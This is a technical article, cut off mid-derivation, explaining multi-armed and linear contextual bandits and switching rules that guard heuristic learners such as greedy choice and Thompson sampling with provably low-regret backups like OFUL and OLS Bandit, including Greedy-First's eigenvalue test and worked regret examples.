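# Guarding a heuristic bandit learner with a provably low-regret backup: how switching rules work, what they guarantee and what they cost

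## Bandits, regret and the parts of a switching rule

In a multi-armed bandit problem, a decision-maker picks one of K actions, called arms, in each of T rounds and receives a random reward whose average depends on the arm. The decision-maker does not know the averages at the start and sees only the reward of the arm it picks. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces the name to "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine, because a gambler facing a row of machines must repeatedly choose which one to play. Clinical trials originally motivated the problem in 1933, and common applications now include advertising, web design and pricing.

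Some bandit algorithms are proven not to do badly on any problem in a given class. Others have no such proof, or only a weak one, but often earn more reward in practice. A switching rule runs the unproven algorithm by default, uses the data collected so far to bound how badly it could be doing, and switches to a proven algorithm when that bound gets too high.

### Contexts and linear rewards

In the basic version of the problem, the stochastic bandit, each arm's rewards are independent draws from a fixed distribution. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) uses the running example of a news site choosing which headline to show. The headlines are the arms, and the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. If the site always shows the same headline, it never finds out whether another would do better, so it must divide its rounds between exploration (trying arms to gain information)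 and exploitation (using what it has learned).

In a contextual bandit, the learner receives a context before each choice, such as the visitor's location. A headline may work well for some visitors and not for others, so the goal is to learn a good policy, a rule that assigns an arm to every context.

In a linear bandit each action is a vector x of d numbers, and its expected reward is the inner product ⟨x, θ\*⟩ with an unknown parameter vector θ\*. Trying one action therefore gives information about every action that shares features with it. The linear bandit includes the other two versions if the contextual rewards are linear in the context. K ordinary arms correspond to K perpendicular unit vectors. *Geometry-Aware Approaches for Balancing Performance and Theoretical Guarantees in Linear Bandits* (Luo and Bayati, 2023) uses a block construction for contexts. With ten arms and a context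 of five numbers, arm i becomes a vector of length 50 that holds the context in its i-th block and zeros elsewhere.

### Regret

Regret is the expected reward lost, summed over all rounds, by not always taking the best action. If μ\* is the best arm's mean reward and μ(aₜ) the mean of the arm played in round t, then

R(T) = T·μ\* − E[ μ(a₁) + … + μ(a_T) ].

The gap Δ of an arm is the difference between μ\* and that arm's mean, so each play of the arm adds Δ to the regret. The growth rate of R(T) matters most. If R(T) grows linearly, the algorithm keeps losing a fixed amount per round, but the average loss per round shrinks towards zero if growth is sublinear, such as √T.

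Regret bounds are either worst-case or Bayesian. A worst-case, or frequentist, bound treats the problem's parameters as fixed and unknown, and must hold for every value they might take. A Bayesian bound averages regret over parameters drawn from a prior distribution. An algorithm with low Bayesian regret can still fail badly on a parameter value to which the prior gives little weight, and it loses its guarantee if the prior is wrong. Slivkins points out that worst-case bounds can be far too pessimistic when the bad cases hardly ever occur. The guarantees of backup algorithms are mostly worst-case, while the favourable experience with heuristics comes mostly from typical cases, so an algorithm's guarantee can differ greatly from its performance in practice.

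### Greedy choice, Thompson sampling, optimism and Exp3

Greedy choice plays the arm with the highest average reward so far. It never explores on purpose.

Thompson sampling keeps a posterior distribution over the unknown parameters, draws one set of values from it, and plays the arm that would be best if those values were true. It therefore plays each arm with the posterior probability that the arm is best. For linear bandits, Luo and Bayati put its Bayesian regret at order d√T, up to logarithms, which is as good as any algorithm can achieve. The worst-case bound is larger by a factor of √d and holds only for a variant that widens the posterior by about √d. Hamidi and Bayati showed in earlier work that this widening is necessary, but the version that does well in experiments is the one without it.

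Upper-confidence-bound algorithms are optimistic, judging each arm by a plausible upper limit on its mean reward. UCB1, the standard one, adds a confidence radius to each arm's average observed reward and plays the arm with the highest sum. In Slivkins's presentation, the radius is √(2 log T / n), where T is the number of rounds and n is the number of times the arm has been played. An arm can have the highest sum because its average is high or because it has little data, so the algorithm also tries arms it has rarely played. UCB1's worst-case regret is of order √(KT log T), where K is the number of arms.

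Exp3 addresses a harder setting, the adversarial bandit, in which an opponent may set the rewards however it likes. The opponent could predict a deterministic player's choices and plan against them, so Exp3 draws arms at random, with probability proportional to a weight it keeps for each arm. It then divides the observed reward by the probability of the arm it drew, to correct for some arms being drawn less often, and multiplies that arm's weight by an exponential function of the result. Its regret against the best single arm is of order √(KT log K).

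### How greedy choice gets stuck

Suppose two arms give a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5, and 0 otherwise, and greedy tries each once. With probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, the better arm fails and the worse one succeeds. Greedy then never returns to the better arm, because that arm's average is 0 and the worse arm's average, which includes a success, always stays above 0. Each later round adds 0.1 to the expected regret in such a run. Averaged over all runs, expected regret is therefore at least about 0.2 × 0.1 × T = 0.02T, or 200 after 10,000 rounds. This bound comes from the one run in five that loses about 1,000.

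From the same start, UCB1 returns to the better arm in round 4. With T = 10,000, the radius after one trial is about 4.3, so the better arm, whose only trial failed, has an index of about 4.3. UCB1 picks the other arm in round 3, but after two trials that arm's index is at most 1 + 3.0 = 4.0, which is lower.

Greedy may still do better than UCB1 over short horizons. Slivkins's proof uses the fact that UCB1 plays an arm only while the arm's gap is at most twice its radius. For a gap of 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, that permits up to about 7,400 plays of the worse arm and a regret of up to about 740, while greedy's regret is at least 200. These are only bounds, so the actual regrets may be closer together, or greedy's may be larger. After a million rounds, UCB1's upper bound is only about 1,100, while greedy's lower bound is 20,000.

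*Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Jedor, Louëdec and Perchet, 2021) gives a similar case with one initial trial per arm and means of 0.9 and 0.1, where the chance of lock-in is at least 0.01. More initial trials lower the risk, but slowly, and regret stays linear in T. The chance that the 0.6 arm fails in all of ten trials is 0.4¹⁰, about one in ten thousand, but a good arm can look worse than its rival without failing every time. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) proves that with N initial samples of each of two arms, and a gap below roughly 1/√N, the probability that greedy never plays the good arm again is at least of order 1/√N.

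*Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) shows that when the possible reward functions form a known finite set, greedy has linear regret for some starting data exactly when the true reward function has a "decoy". A decoy is another possible reward function whose best arm is actually suboptimal and has the same mean reward under both functions. Once greedy settles on that arm, the rewards it sees are consistent with the decoy, so greedy can't detect its mistake from them. In linear bandits, almost all instances have decoys. In linear contextual bandits, greedy can succeed or fail. It succeeds if the contexts are diverse enough, because their variety provides the exploration.

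The case for keeping greedy is empirical. Jedor and colleagues point to a large comparison of contextual bandit algorithms in which it came second, extremely close to the winner, and their own experiments favour it when there are many arms and few rounds. It also needs little computation, whereas optimistic algorithms for linear bandits can require solving a computationally hard problem in every round.

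### Confidence ellipsoids and the d√T bound

A monitor must compute, from data alone, how wrong the current estimates could be. For linear bandits, the standard tools for this come from *Improved Algorithms for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári), and several rules in later sections use them.

Suppose the algorithm has played actions x₁, …, xₜ and received rewards r₁, …, rₜ. The regularised least-squares estimate of θ\* is

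θ̂ = V⁻¹(r₁x₁ + … + rₜxₜ), where V = λI + x₁x₁ᵀ + … + xₜxₜᵀ.

The constant λ > 0 keeps V invertible. The matrix V records how much data has been collected in each direction. The V-inverse norm, written ‖x‖ = √(xᵀV⁻¹x) from here on, is larger when there is less data about action x. For ordinary arms, written as unit vectors, it equals 1/√(λ + n), where n is the number of times the arm has been played, so it has the same role as UCB1's radius.

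The confidence set, meaning the set of parameter values still compatible with the data at a chosen probability level, is an ellipsoid around the estimate. It contains every θ with

(θ − θ̂)ᵀV(θ − θ̂) ≤ β², where β = σ√(d log((1 + tL²/λ)/δ)) + √λ·S.

Here σ is the scale of the noise, L is the largest length of an action, and S is a known bound on the length of θ\*. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true parameter lies in the ellipsoid in all rounds at once, so a monitor can check the ellipsoid any number of times without weakening the guarantee. When the true parameter does lie in the ellipsoid in all rounds, the estimated reward of any action x is within β‖x‖ of its true reward.

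The proof's only assumption about how the algorithm chose its actions is that it fixed each one before that round's noise occurred. Choices that depend on past rewards break the independence that textbook confidence intervals rely on, and Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues note that several earlier papers went wrong on this point. Because the proof doesn't need that independence, a switching rule can build a valid ellipsoid from data gathered by a heuristic, however erratic.

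OFUL, the linear counterpart of UCB1, plays the action with the highest plausible reward, ⟨x, θ̂⟩ + β‖x‖. If x\* is the best action and x the one OFUL plays, then

⟨x\*, θ\*⟩ ≤ ⟨x\*, θ̂⟩ + β‖x\*‖ ≤ ⟨x, θ̂⟩ + β‖x‖ ≤ ⟨x, θ\*⟩ + 2β‖x‖.

The outer inequalities hold because the true parameter lies in the ellipsoid, and the middle one holds because OFUL picked x as the maximiser. The loss in the round is thus at most 2β‖x‖, which does not depend on x\*. Greedy maximises ⟨x, θ̂⟩ alone, so the same steps give a loss of at most β‖x\*‖ + β‖x‖. This bound includes the uncertainty about the best action, which need not shrink if greedy never plays that action or a similar one. In the two-arm example, that uncertainty stays forever at its value after one trial.

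It remains to add up the rounds. Playing x multiplies the determinant of V by exactly 1 + ‖x‖². The determinant starts at λᵈ and, with actions of bounded length, can grow only polynomially in T, so the norms cannot stay large for long. This is the elliptical potential lemma. If λ is at least 1 and at least L², it gives

‖x₁‖² + … + ‖x_T‖² ≤ 2d log(1 + TL²/(dλ)),

each norm being taken with the matrix V as it stood before that play. The inequality is true of any sequence of actions. With d = 10, L = λ = 1 and 10,000 rounds, the sum is at most about 138. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the sum of the norms themselves is at most √T times the square root of this bound, hence of order √(dT) up to logarithms. Multiplying by 2β, itself of order √d, gives OFUL's regret: order d√T, up to logarithms.

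The bound has the best possible order, but its constants are large. In the same example, with σ = S = 1 and δ = 0.01, the bound is about 30,000, which exceeds the maximum possible regret of 20,000 (expected rewards here lie between −1 and 1). After a million rounds, the bound is about 440,000 and the maximum possible regret is two million. A switching rule whose threshold comes from such a formula can be slow to react.

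### The parts of a switching rule

The heuristic learner is the algorithm that acts by default, and the backup is an algorithm or policy with a proven guarantee. The monitor is the computation that determines, from the data seen so far, whether the heuristic learner may act. It usually uses the exposure, an upper bound, computable from the data, on how much regret the heuristic learner may be incurring. Some monitors instead track a substitute, such as how evenly the data cover the different directions, and a separate proof connects that substitute to regret. The backup takes control when the exposure passes a fixed level, called the threshold.

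A switching rule may switch to the backup permanently or choose between the two learners in each round. Greedy-First, which the next section covers, switches permanently. Designs also differ in whether the backup inherits the heuristic learner's data. OFUL can inherit it because its confidence ellipsoid is valid however past actions were chosen. This does not weaken OFUL's regret bound, because the potential lemma limits a sum over all rounds, and the rounds already played have used up part of that limit. A backup whose proof depends on its own randomisation or exploration schedule may have to start without the earlier data.

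For a one-way switch after round τ, regret splits into two parts:

R(T) = E[loss of the heuristic learner in rounds 1 to τ] + E[loss of the backup in rounds τ + 1 to T],

with τ = T if the switch never happens. The round τ is itself random, because it depends on the rewards. If the backup's guarantee B(T) holds from whatever round it starts in, the second part is at most B(T). If the threshold also keeps the first part to the order of B(T), the whole is of that order too. The result is a no-harm guarantee, a proof that adding the heuristic learner leaves the order of the backup's regret bound unchanged, however bad the heuristic is. For a per-round switch the sum has many alternating pieces, and a proof usually bounds each round's loss separately. In a linear bandit it is enough that every round, whichever algorithm chose the action, loses at most a constant times β‖x‖, because the potential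 lemma covers the mixed sequence as a whole.

Late detection increases the first part. If greedy has locked on to the worse arm in the two-arm example and the monitor detects this after 5,000 rounds, about 500 units of reward have been lost, and no backup can recover them. Slivkins's elimination rule for two arms limits the regret from waiting. It alternates the arms until their confidence intervals separate, then permanently drops the arm with the lower interval. A long wait can occur only if the arms are nearly equal, so the regret before the decision is at most of order √(t log T) after t rounds. That argument requires both intervals to keep shrinking, which a heuristic learner does not ensure.

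A false alarm is a switch to the backup when the heuristic learner would have done well, and it increases the second part. The backup then incurs regret from unnecessary exploration, and after a one-way switch this continues until the end. No monitor can rule this out. Suppose that one arm failed on its only trial and the other has succeeded in half of 5,000 plays. The first arm's mean could still be anything up to 1, while the second's is at least 0.44 by UCB1's radius, so the exposure is 0.56 per round. Switching helps if the first arm's true mean is 0.6 but is a false alarm if it is 0.4. The data are the same in both cases, so the monitor switches in both or in neither, and raising the threshold enough to avoid the false alarm also prevents the useful switch.

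## Greedy-First: one permanent switch from greedy choice to forced exploration

Greedy-First is a switching rule for contextual bandits with linear rewards. It acts greedily until the data on some arm are too few or too uniform, then switches permanently to an algorithm that explores on a fixed schedule. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, designed it for settings where exploration is costly or unethical. A doctor, for instance, may be unwilling to give a patient a treatment that looks worse just to learn about it. Greedy-First explores only if the data prove inadequate, whereas conservative bandits explore from the start on a budget set by a known baseline.

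Each arm i has its own unknown vector θᵢ of d numbers, and its expected reward in context x is ⟨x, θᵢ⟩. Greedy estimates θᵢ by least squares from the rounds in which it played arm i. The switching rule takes two inputs, a warm-up length t0 and a rate λ0, and works as follows:

1. For the first t0 rounds, act greedily without any check.
2. After each later round t, compute for every arm the matrix Vᵢ, the sum of xxᵀ over the contexts in which greedy chose that arm.
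3. If the smallest eigenvalue of every Vᵢ is at least λ0·t/4, continue greedily.
4. At the first failure, give all remaining rounds to the backup, OLS Bandit.

OLS Bandit (after "ordinary least squares") plays every arm q times in a row at scheduled times, whatever the context. With K arms, these blocks start after rounds 0, Kq, 3Kq, 7Kq and so on, so they become rarer. For two arms and q = 10, the first 10,000 rounds contain nine blocks, or 180 forced rounds. In other rounds, the algorithm first uses only the forced samples to discard any arm whose estimated reward is more than h/2 below the highest estimate, where h is the minimum lead the best arm is assumed to have in typical contexts. It then plays the remaining arm with the highest estimate from all the data. Earlier rewards don't influence the forced samples, so an unlucky start can't exclude an arm for good.

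### What the smallest eigenvalue measures

The matrix Vᵢ is the matrix V of the previous section without the λI term, computed only from arm i's contexts. For any unit vector u, uᵀVᵢu is the sum of ⟨x, u⟩² over those contexts, and the smallest eigenvalue of Vᵢ is the minimum of this sum over all u. It measures how much information the data give about the direction they cover worst. If an arm has had 1,000 contexts in the plane that all lie on one line through the origin, its smallest eigenvalue is zero, and the data give no information about how its reward changes perpendicular to that line.

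The error of the least-squares estimate is Vᵢ⁻¹ times the sum of noise × context over the arm's rounds, so the error's length is at most the length of that sum divided by the smallest eigenvalue of Vᵢ. The sum grows only like √t because the noise partly cancels. If the eigenvalue grows at least like λ0·t/4, the error shrinks like 1/√t.

Passing the test is itself a random event that depends on the data, which could have biased this argument. Bastani and colleagues avoid the problem by bounding the probability that the eigenvalue is large and the estimate is nevertheless far off. For noise of scale σ and contexts of length at most x_max, the probability that the eigenvalue is at least λt and the error at least χ is no more than

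2d·exp(−λ²tχ² / (2dσ²x_max²)).

### Covariate diversity

Covariate diversity is a condition on the contexts under which greedy collects such data without trying to. It requires that, for every vector u, the smallest eigenvalue of

E[ xxᵀ · 1{⟨x, u⟩ ≥ 0} ]

is at least λ0 > 0. In other words, if a plane through the origin cuts the set of contexts in two, the contexts on either side still vary in every direction.

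With two arms, greedy plays arm 1 exactly when ⟨x, θ̂₁ − θ̂₂⟩ is positive, so it always divides the contexts by a plane through the origin. Each arm receives the contexts on one side, which are varied enough to correct the estimates however wrong they are. Each arm's matrix grows in expectation by at least λ0/2 per round in every direction (the factor of 1/2 allows for ties in the proof). The test requires only half that growth, λ0/4 per round, to allow for random variation.

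The condition holds for contexts uniform on a ball around the origin, for truncated Gaussians centred at the origin, and for vectors of independent fair ±1 entries. It fails if every context includes a constant 1, which is the usual way to give each arm a base reward. If u is −1 in that coordinate and 0 elsewhere, then ⟨x, u⟩ = −1 for every context x, so no contexts lie on one side of the plane. Greedy can then rate one arm above the other for every context, as in the two-arm example of the previous section, where the constant was in effect the only feature. The argument also fails with three or more arms, because an arm must beat all the others to be chosen, and it may do so only in a narrow wedge of contexts, or nowhere.

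### The regret bound and its two cases

Greedy-First's regret bound does not need covariate diversity. Bastani and colleagues prove that

R(T) ≤ C·log T + 2·t0·x_max·b_max,

where b_max bounds the length of the θᵢ. The proof needs contexts that are independent draws from one fixed distribution (i.i.d.), and a margin condition. This condition says that for any two arms, the probability that their expected rewards differ by more than 0 but at most κ is no more than C₀κ, for some constant C₀. Near-ties between arms must therefore be rare. OLS Bandit adds a requirement of its own. Every arm must either lead by h in a sufficiently varied set of contexts or trail the best arm by h in all of them.

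Expected rewards lie between −x_max·b_max and x_max·b_max, so each of the t0 warm-up rounds adds at most 2·x_max·b_max to the regret. After the warm-up, there are two cases.

Suppose first that the rule never switches. The test has then held in every round, so all estimation errors e are of order 1/√t. Greedy can choose the wrong arm only if the true gap between the two arms is at most 2·x_max·e, and by the margin condition such a context arrives with probability at most 2C₀·x_max·e. The expected loss in the round is at most the product of these two bounds, 4C₀·x_max²·e², which is of order 1/t. These losses add up to order log T. The probability bound requires i.i.d. contexts, because the new context must be independent of the estimates from earlier rounds. The argument doesn't need covariate diversity, which served only to show that the eigenvalues grow, because the test has checked that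 directly.

If the rule switches after round τ, the same argument limits greedy's regret to order log τ up to that point. OLS Bandit then starts afresh on contexts that are independent of everything before, so its guarantee applies and it adds regret of at most order log(T − τ). The total is of order log T whatever τ is, so the rule has a no-harm guarantee. No algorithm can achieve a better order on this class of problems.

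Logarithmic regret is much lower than OFUL's √T, but OFUL's bound allows arbitrary sequences of contexts and needs no margin condition. Bastani and colleagues show that greedy's regret bound, for two arms with covariate diversity, grows as the margin condition weakens. If the probability of a gap below κ is of order κ^α with α < 1, the bound rises to order T^((1−α)/2), which is √T at α = 0.

As with OFUL's bound, the constant C is very large. The part of C that comes from greedy is proportional to 1/λ0². This part exceeds 490,000 for two arms with parameters one unit apart, contexts uniform in the three-dimensional unit ball and noise variance 0.25. In this example, the bound after 10,000 rounds is above 4.5 million, although regret can't exceed 20,000 when the parameters have length at most 1.

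### How long a warm-up the false-alarm bound requires

If there are two arms and covariate diversity holds with the chosen λ0, greedy would do well on its own and any switch is a false alarm. Bastani and colleagues bound its probability by

δ = 2d·exp(−t0·C₁)/C₁, with C₁ = λ0/(40·x_max²).

In the three-dimensional unit ball, the average of xxᵀ is the identity matrix divided by d + 2 = 5. A plane through the centre leaves half of this on each side, so λ0 = 0.1. With x_max = 1 this gives C₁ = 0.0025 and

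δ = 2,400·exp(−0.0025·t0).

Bringing δ down to 0.05 takes about 4,300 warm-up rounds. The first 3,100 only bring the bound below 1, where it becomes informative, and going from 5% to 1% takes 640 more. If b_max is 1, a warm-up of 4,300 rounds adds about 8,600 to the regret bound, or 43% of the worst possible regret over 10,000 rounds. Greedy won't lose nearly that much if the contexts are diverse. But if it settles on a bad arm in round 50, Greedy-First can't switch to exploration for more than 4,000 rounds.

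The formula is far too cautious in this example, where a warm-up of a few hundred rounds would make false alarms very rare. Each arm's matrix grows by 0.1 per round on average in every direction, four times the rate the test requires. After 500 rounds, the total in any one direction is about 50, with a standard deviation of about 4, and the threshold is 12.5.

### Simulations and patient data

Bastani and colleagues compared Greedy-First with plain greedy, OFUL, OLS Bandit and two versions of Thompson sampling. They generated 1,000 random problems for each of four scenarios. Each problem had two arms, three-dimensional contexts, noise variance 0.25 and 10,000 rounds. Contexts came from a truncated Gaussian, which satisfies covariate diversity, but in two scenarios they broke this condition by adding a constant. They also varied whether the competing algorithms received correct information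 about the prior and the noise.

| Scenario | Runs in which Greedy-First switched | Lowest average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse contexts, correct prior | 0 of 1,000 | Greedy and Greedy-First |
| Diverse contexts, wrong prior | 0 of 1,000 | Greedy and Greedy-First |
| Added constant, correct prior | 69 of 1,000 | Greedy-First |
| Added constant, wrong prior | 139 of 1,000 | Greedy-First |

In the last two scenarios, plain greedy did very badly, and its average regret grew linearly. Greedy-First stayed greedy in at least 86% of those runs and still had the lowest average regret, so greedy's failures in a minority of runs must account for most of its regret. OLS Bandit avoids those failures too, but it explores in every run, including those that don't need it.

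With five arms, the results depended on the dimension d. At d = 7, Greedy-First nearly tied with greedy for first place. At d = 3, greedy did poorly because it often dropped a good arm early, while Greedy-First came close to the best algorithms.

The same paper tests the algorithms on four health datasets, treating each diagnosis or dose category as an arm and giving a reward of 1 for the correct one. The results are averages over 100 random orderings of the patients. On EEG recordings (14 features, two arms) and eye movements (27 features, three arms), greedy and Greedy-First did best and no switch was necessary. On cardiotocography recordings of fetal heart rate (35 features, three arms), greedy got stuck, and Greedy-First had the lowest regret, with OLS Bandit just behind.

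On the fourth dataset, which concerns doses of the blood thinner warfarin (93 features, three arms), the switch increased regret. Very few patients need the high dose. Greedy never prescribed it and had the lowest regret, because over so few patients, ignoring that dose added less regret than learning who needed it. Greedy-First detected the lack of data, switched, and came second. Bastani and colleagues expect it to overtake greedy with more patients. They also note that the 0–1 reward counts all errors equally, and that greedy would do poorly if errors on high-dose patients were penalized more heavily, though a doctor would probably care more about those errors than about the regret ranking.

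### Other evidence on when greedy is enough

The broadest empirical support for the greedy algorithm comes from a comparison by Bietti, Agarwal and Langford on 524 public datasets. Bastani and colleagues report that greedy had lower regret than a wide range of bandit algorithms on more than 400 of them.

Later theoretical work extended the idea that varied contexts can replace exploration. In *A Smoothed Analysis of the Greedy Algorithm for the Linear Contextual Bandit Problem* (Kannan, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018), an adversary chooses the contexts and random noise is then added to them. Greedy can still achieve the best possible regret rate, even if the noise is small. *Greedy Algorithm almost Dominates in Smoothed Contextual Bandits* (2020) shows that when the data are diverse enough, greedy almost matches the best Bayesian regret rate any algorithm can achieve on the same problem,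 because greedy collects enough data to simulate a run of any other algorithm.

Greedy's success depends on linear rewards as much as on diverse contexts. Slivkins and colleagues found that greedy fails on almost all contextual problems in which the learner knows only that rewards change gradually with the context. They also showed that, when the set of possible reward functions is finite, if greedy has sublinear regret from any starting data, so does any algorithm that stops playing an arm once the data clearly identify it as suboptimal. Greedy's success on such a problem therefore mainly indicates that the problem is easy.

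*RIE-Greedy* (Li, de Queiroz Casanova and colleagues, 2026) gets its exploration from randomness in model training rather than from diverse contexts. Context diversity is hard to verify in practice, and it may not suffice when rewards drift over time. The paper studies greedy choice on top of boosted trees, a flexible model for which no simple eigenvalue test exists. Standard training sets aside a random part of the data and stops when the model no longer improves on it. The random split makes the fitted model vary most where the evidence is weak, so greedy sometimes tries the other arm. The paper shows that this is equivalent to Thompson sampling when there are two arms and no contexts. In simulations based on large business applications, the method did well against algorithms that explore deliberately.

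Zhou, Li and Wang (2026), in *The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits*, drop contexts and start each arm with some imaginary successes and trials. If every arm starts with five imaginary successes in five trials, an arm that fails on its first real trial scores 5/6 rather than 0, and greedy returns to it once its rival's score falls below that. The probability of lock-in decreases exponentially as the imaginary data increase, but greedy loses more reward by trying poor arms for longer. With suitable settings, this version matched or beat Thompson sampling and other leading algorithms over finite horizons. It can still lock on to a bad arm, so a monitor would remain useful over a long enough horizon.

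In some problems the objective keeps choices random. Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, study contextual bandits with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The best policy is a probability distribution over actions, and the greedy learner samples from the distribution that its current reward estimates imply. The learner's regret grows only like a power of log T. As the penalty weakens, deliberate exploration gives a better regret bound than greedy sampling.

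### Where the test goes wrong

An arm that is never best always triggers the switch. To keep regret logarithmic, an algorithm must play such an arm less and less often, but the test requires the arm's eigenvalue to grow in proportion to t. In the unit-ball example, an arm must be played in at least 7.5% of all rounds to pass the test. Abandoning a useless arm is correct, so the switch is a false alarm. Bastani and colleagues suggest that a person could then decide whether to drop the arm or let the exploration begin. That is reasonable for three treatments but less so for a news site with hundreds of headlines. With λ0 = 0.1 and more than eight arms, the test must eventually fail even if every arm is useful, because the contexts don't vary enough for all of them to pass.

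A lower λ0 makes switches rarer, but halving it quadruples greedy's part of the constant C. The right value depends on the distribution of contexts, which is usually unknown. Bastani and colleagues therefore suggest estimating λ0 at the end of the warm-up by taking the smallest eigenvalue across all arms and dividing it by 2·t0. If the estimate is zero, the rule switches immediately.

With this estimate, the test can't fail before round 8·t0, because the threshold in round t equals the smallest eigenvalue at t0 multiplied by t/(8·t0), and eigenvalues never decrease as data accumulate. If greedy abandons a good arm during the warm-up after a few varied plays, the poor coverage keeps the threshold low for the rest of the run. With t0 = 4,300, the switch couldn't happen before round 34,400. In a run of 10,000 rounds, any warm-up longer than 1,250 rounds rules out a later switch. Bastani and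 colleagues found that their results changed very little with t0, but they tested this in only one of their simulated settings.

Because the switch is permanent, OLS Bandit keeps forcing samples of every arm even if the data soon show that the greedy choices were correct. The number of forced rounds grows only logarithmically, so the lost reward may be small, but in a clinical trial each forced round means choosing a patient's treatment without using their medical record.

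The test also doesn't account for how far apart the estimated rewards are. Two hundred plays may be enough to show that an arm is much worse than its rival, but the arm will still fail the test once t is large enough. Luo and Bayati's rules, TS-MR and Greedy-MR, instead use the whole confidence ellipsoid and determine before every action whether the heuristic learner may act.

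## TS-MR and Greedy-MR: a regret bound recomputed before every action

In experiments, Thompson sampling and greedy choice often have lower regret than OFUL, but only OFUL has a worst-case bound of order d√T. Luo and Bayati designed TS-MR and Greedy-MR (MR stands for "maximum regret") to keep the heuristics' performance and add OFUL's guarantee. Before every action, both algorithms use the confidence ellipsoid to compute how large the heuristic learner's loss could be. If it exceeds a threshold, OFUL chooses the action in that round. The heuristic learner can act again in the next round, so a false alarm affects only one round, whereas in Greedy-First it affects the rest of the run.

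### Widening the posterior

The older remedy for Thompson sampling changes the algorithm itself. Linear Thompson sampling draws its parameter θ̃ from a normal posterior centered on the estimate θ̂. The TS-Freq variant widens this posterior by a factor of about √d, which makes the draw optimistic with at least constant probability, meaning that the best reward under θ̃ is at least as high as the best true reward. TS-Freq comes from the first worst-case proofs, by Agrawal and Goyal and by Abeille and Lazaric.

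*On Worst-case Regret of Linear Thompson Sampling* (Hamidi and Bayati, 2020) explains the factor √d with an example. Suppose the learner can choose only between the zero vector, which always has expected reward 0, and an action A with a positive true reward but a negative estimated reward. Thompson sampling plays A only if the random displacement θ̃ − θ̂ offsets the underestimate. The displacement has a random direction, so in d dimensions only about 1/√d of its length lies along A. If A points along the estimation error θ\* − θ̂, however, the full length of the error contributes to the underestimate. Widening the sampling distribution by a factor of √d makes the displacement along A comparable to the error.

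Such an unlucky alignment can arise without an adversary, simply because Thompson sampling starts from a wrong prior. In one of Hamidi and Bayati's examples, θ\* has 3n coordinates, drawn independently with mean m > 0 and, in the simplest case, variance 1. Thompson sampling assumes that the mean is 0. There are three fixed actions:

- the zero vector
- A′, which is −1/√n in the first n coordinates and 0 in the others
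- A, which equals A′ in the first n coordinates and is 1/√n in the other 2n.

The expected reward is about −m√n for A′ and +m√n for A. With probability 1/4, Thompson sampling plays A′ first and receives a reward of about −m√n. Because A shares its first n coordinates with A′, the estimated rewards of both fall to about −m√n/2. For m = 1 and n = 400, the sampled reward of A then has mean −10 and standard deviation 1.6, so it is positive in roughly one of eight billion draws. In almost every round, Thompson sampling plays the zero vector, loses about 20, and learns nothing that could change its estimates. TS-Freq widens the distribution by a factor of √1200 ≈ 35, which makes the sampled reward of A positive in about 43% of draws, so it soon recovers.

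Hamidi and Bayati prove that regret in this example grows linearly for a number of rounds that is exponential in the dimension. A second example, with action sets that change on a fixed schedule, shows that Thompson sampling can fail even when the rewards contain no noise, because it assumes they are noisy.

*Posterior Tempering Explains Variance Inflation in Linear and Generalized Linear Thompson Sampling* (2026) interprets the widening as tempering, which means giving the data less weight when computing the posterior. *Learning to Sparsify Stochastic Linear Bandits with Nearly Minimax-Optimal Regret* (2026) cites the linear-regret examples and replaces the widening with "feel-good" Thompson sampling, a variant that changes the posterior to favour optimistic parameters.

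### Widening it only when the ellipsoid is thin

TS-Freq explores more in every problem, including the many in which plain Thompson sampling works well. Hamidi and Bayati therefore proposed widening the posterior only when the confidence ellipsoid is much longer in some directions than in others. If s₁, …, s_d are the eigenvalues of V⁻¹ and s_max is the largest, their thinness coefficient is

ψ = √( d·s_max / (s₁ + … + s_d) ).

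ψ equals 1 when the posterior is equally uncertain in every direction and approaches √d when one direction is far more uncertain than all the others. The algorithm widens the posterior by a moderate constant factor while ψ is below a limit and by the full amount otherwise, so it already switches round by round, with TS-Freq as the backup. Its regret is of order d√T, up to logarithmic factors, if ψ rarely exceeds the limit and the best action's direction varies enough between rounds.

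In a simulation with 50 dimensions and 100 random actions per round, the limit was 2 and the moderate factor was 5. The coefficient stayed close to 1 in later rounds, and regret was much closer to plain Thompson sampling's than to TS-Freq's.

However, the coefficient does not reveal the failure in the wrong-prior example. After one play of A′, one eigenvalue of V⁻¹ is 1/2 and the other 1,199 are 1, so the ellipsoid is almost a sphere and ψ is almost exactly 1. The theorem does not cover this case because the best action is always the same. The coefficient depends on the ellipsoid's shape but not on its position, and the position determines which actions could still be best.

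### One family for OFUL, greedy and Thompson sampling

Luo and Bayati analyse these algorithms together as members of a family called POFUL, short for "pivot OFUL". A member of the family first picks a parameter θ̃, the pivot, such that

(θ̃ − θ̂)ᵀV(θ̃ − θ̂) ≤ ι²β²,

and then plays the action x̃ that maximises

⟨x, θ̃⟩ + τβ‖x‖.

As before, β is the radius of the confidence ellipsoid and ‖x‖ is the V-inverse norm. The inflation parameter ι limits the pivot's distance from the estimate, in units of β. The optimism parameter τ sets the size of the bonus for uncertain actions. Greedy has ι = τ = 0, and OFUL has ι = 0 and τ = 1. Thompson sampling has τ = 0 and a random pivot, which satisfies the inequality with high probability if ι is of constant order, up to logarithms. For TS-Freq, ι is of order √d.

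To bound the loss in one round, let x\* be the best action and split the loss into four parts:

⟨x\*, θ\*⟩ − ⟨x̃, θ\*⟩ = ⟨x\*, θ\* − θ̃⟩ + (⟨x\*, θ̃⟩ − ⟨x̃, θ̃⟩) + ⟨x̃, θ̃ − θ̂⟩ + ⟨x̃, θ̂ − θ\*⟩.

The true parameter is within β of θ̂ and the pivot within ιβ, so the first part is at most (1 + ι)β‖x\*‖. The second is at most τβ(‖x̃‖ − ‖x\*‖), because x̃ maximises the pivot's reward plus the bonus. The remaining parts are at most ιβ‖x̃‖ and β‖x̃‖. Adding everything gives

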